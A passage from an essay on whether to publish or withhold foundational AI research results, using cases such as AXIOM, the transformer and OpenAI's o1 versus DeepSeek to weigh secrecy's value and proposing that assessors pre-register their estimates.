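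On this evidence, it seems reasonable to give AXIOM's design about a 1% chance of becoming central. With the payoffs in the example, publishing would then be worth about 2.6 units and private sharing about 1.9. That 1% estimate should rise if someone replaces the built-in assumptions with learned ones and the scores keep improving in harder environments.

### How much the cases can tell an assessor

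Because these questions were written with knowledge of what happened, it isn't much of a test that they identify the transformer as risky and logical induction as safe. In 1990 they would have misled an assessor about neural networks, because large networks ran badly on the available hardware and nobody had shown how much they gained from more data.

Eight cases are also too few to reveal a rare danger. If one foundational result in fifty greatly sped up dangerous AI, a random set of eight would have an 85% chance of containing none. These eight aren't a random set either, since they all concern probability and the same people appear in several of them. A study of evolutionary algorithms or symbolic logic might suggest different questions.

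The evidence about secrecy is even thinner, because there is usually no way to tell what a secret result would have done. Occasionally, though, somebody else finds it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that gave comparable results. This suggests that withholding those details gained OpenAI only a few months. Keeping the whole model secret might have gained more time, because OpenAI's announcement had told competitors that reinforcement learning was worth trying.

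Assessors could collect better evidence by recording their estimates before anyone knows the outcome. For each result, they would write down the probability that it becomes central, the parts they expect to transfer, and how long they think a rival would take to find it. They could seal the records of secret work and open them ten years later. If they had given each of 200 results a 5% chance of becoming central and none had, they would have good reason to think they had been withholding too much.
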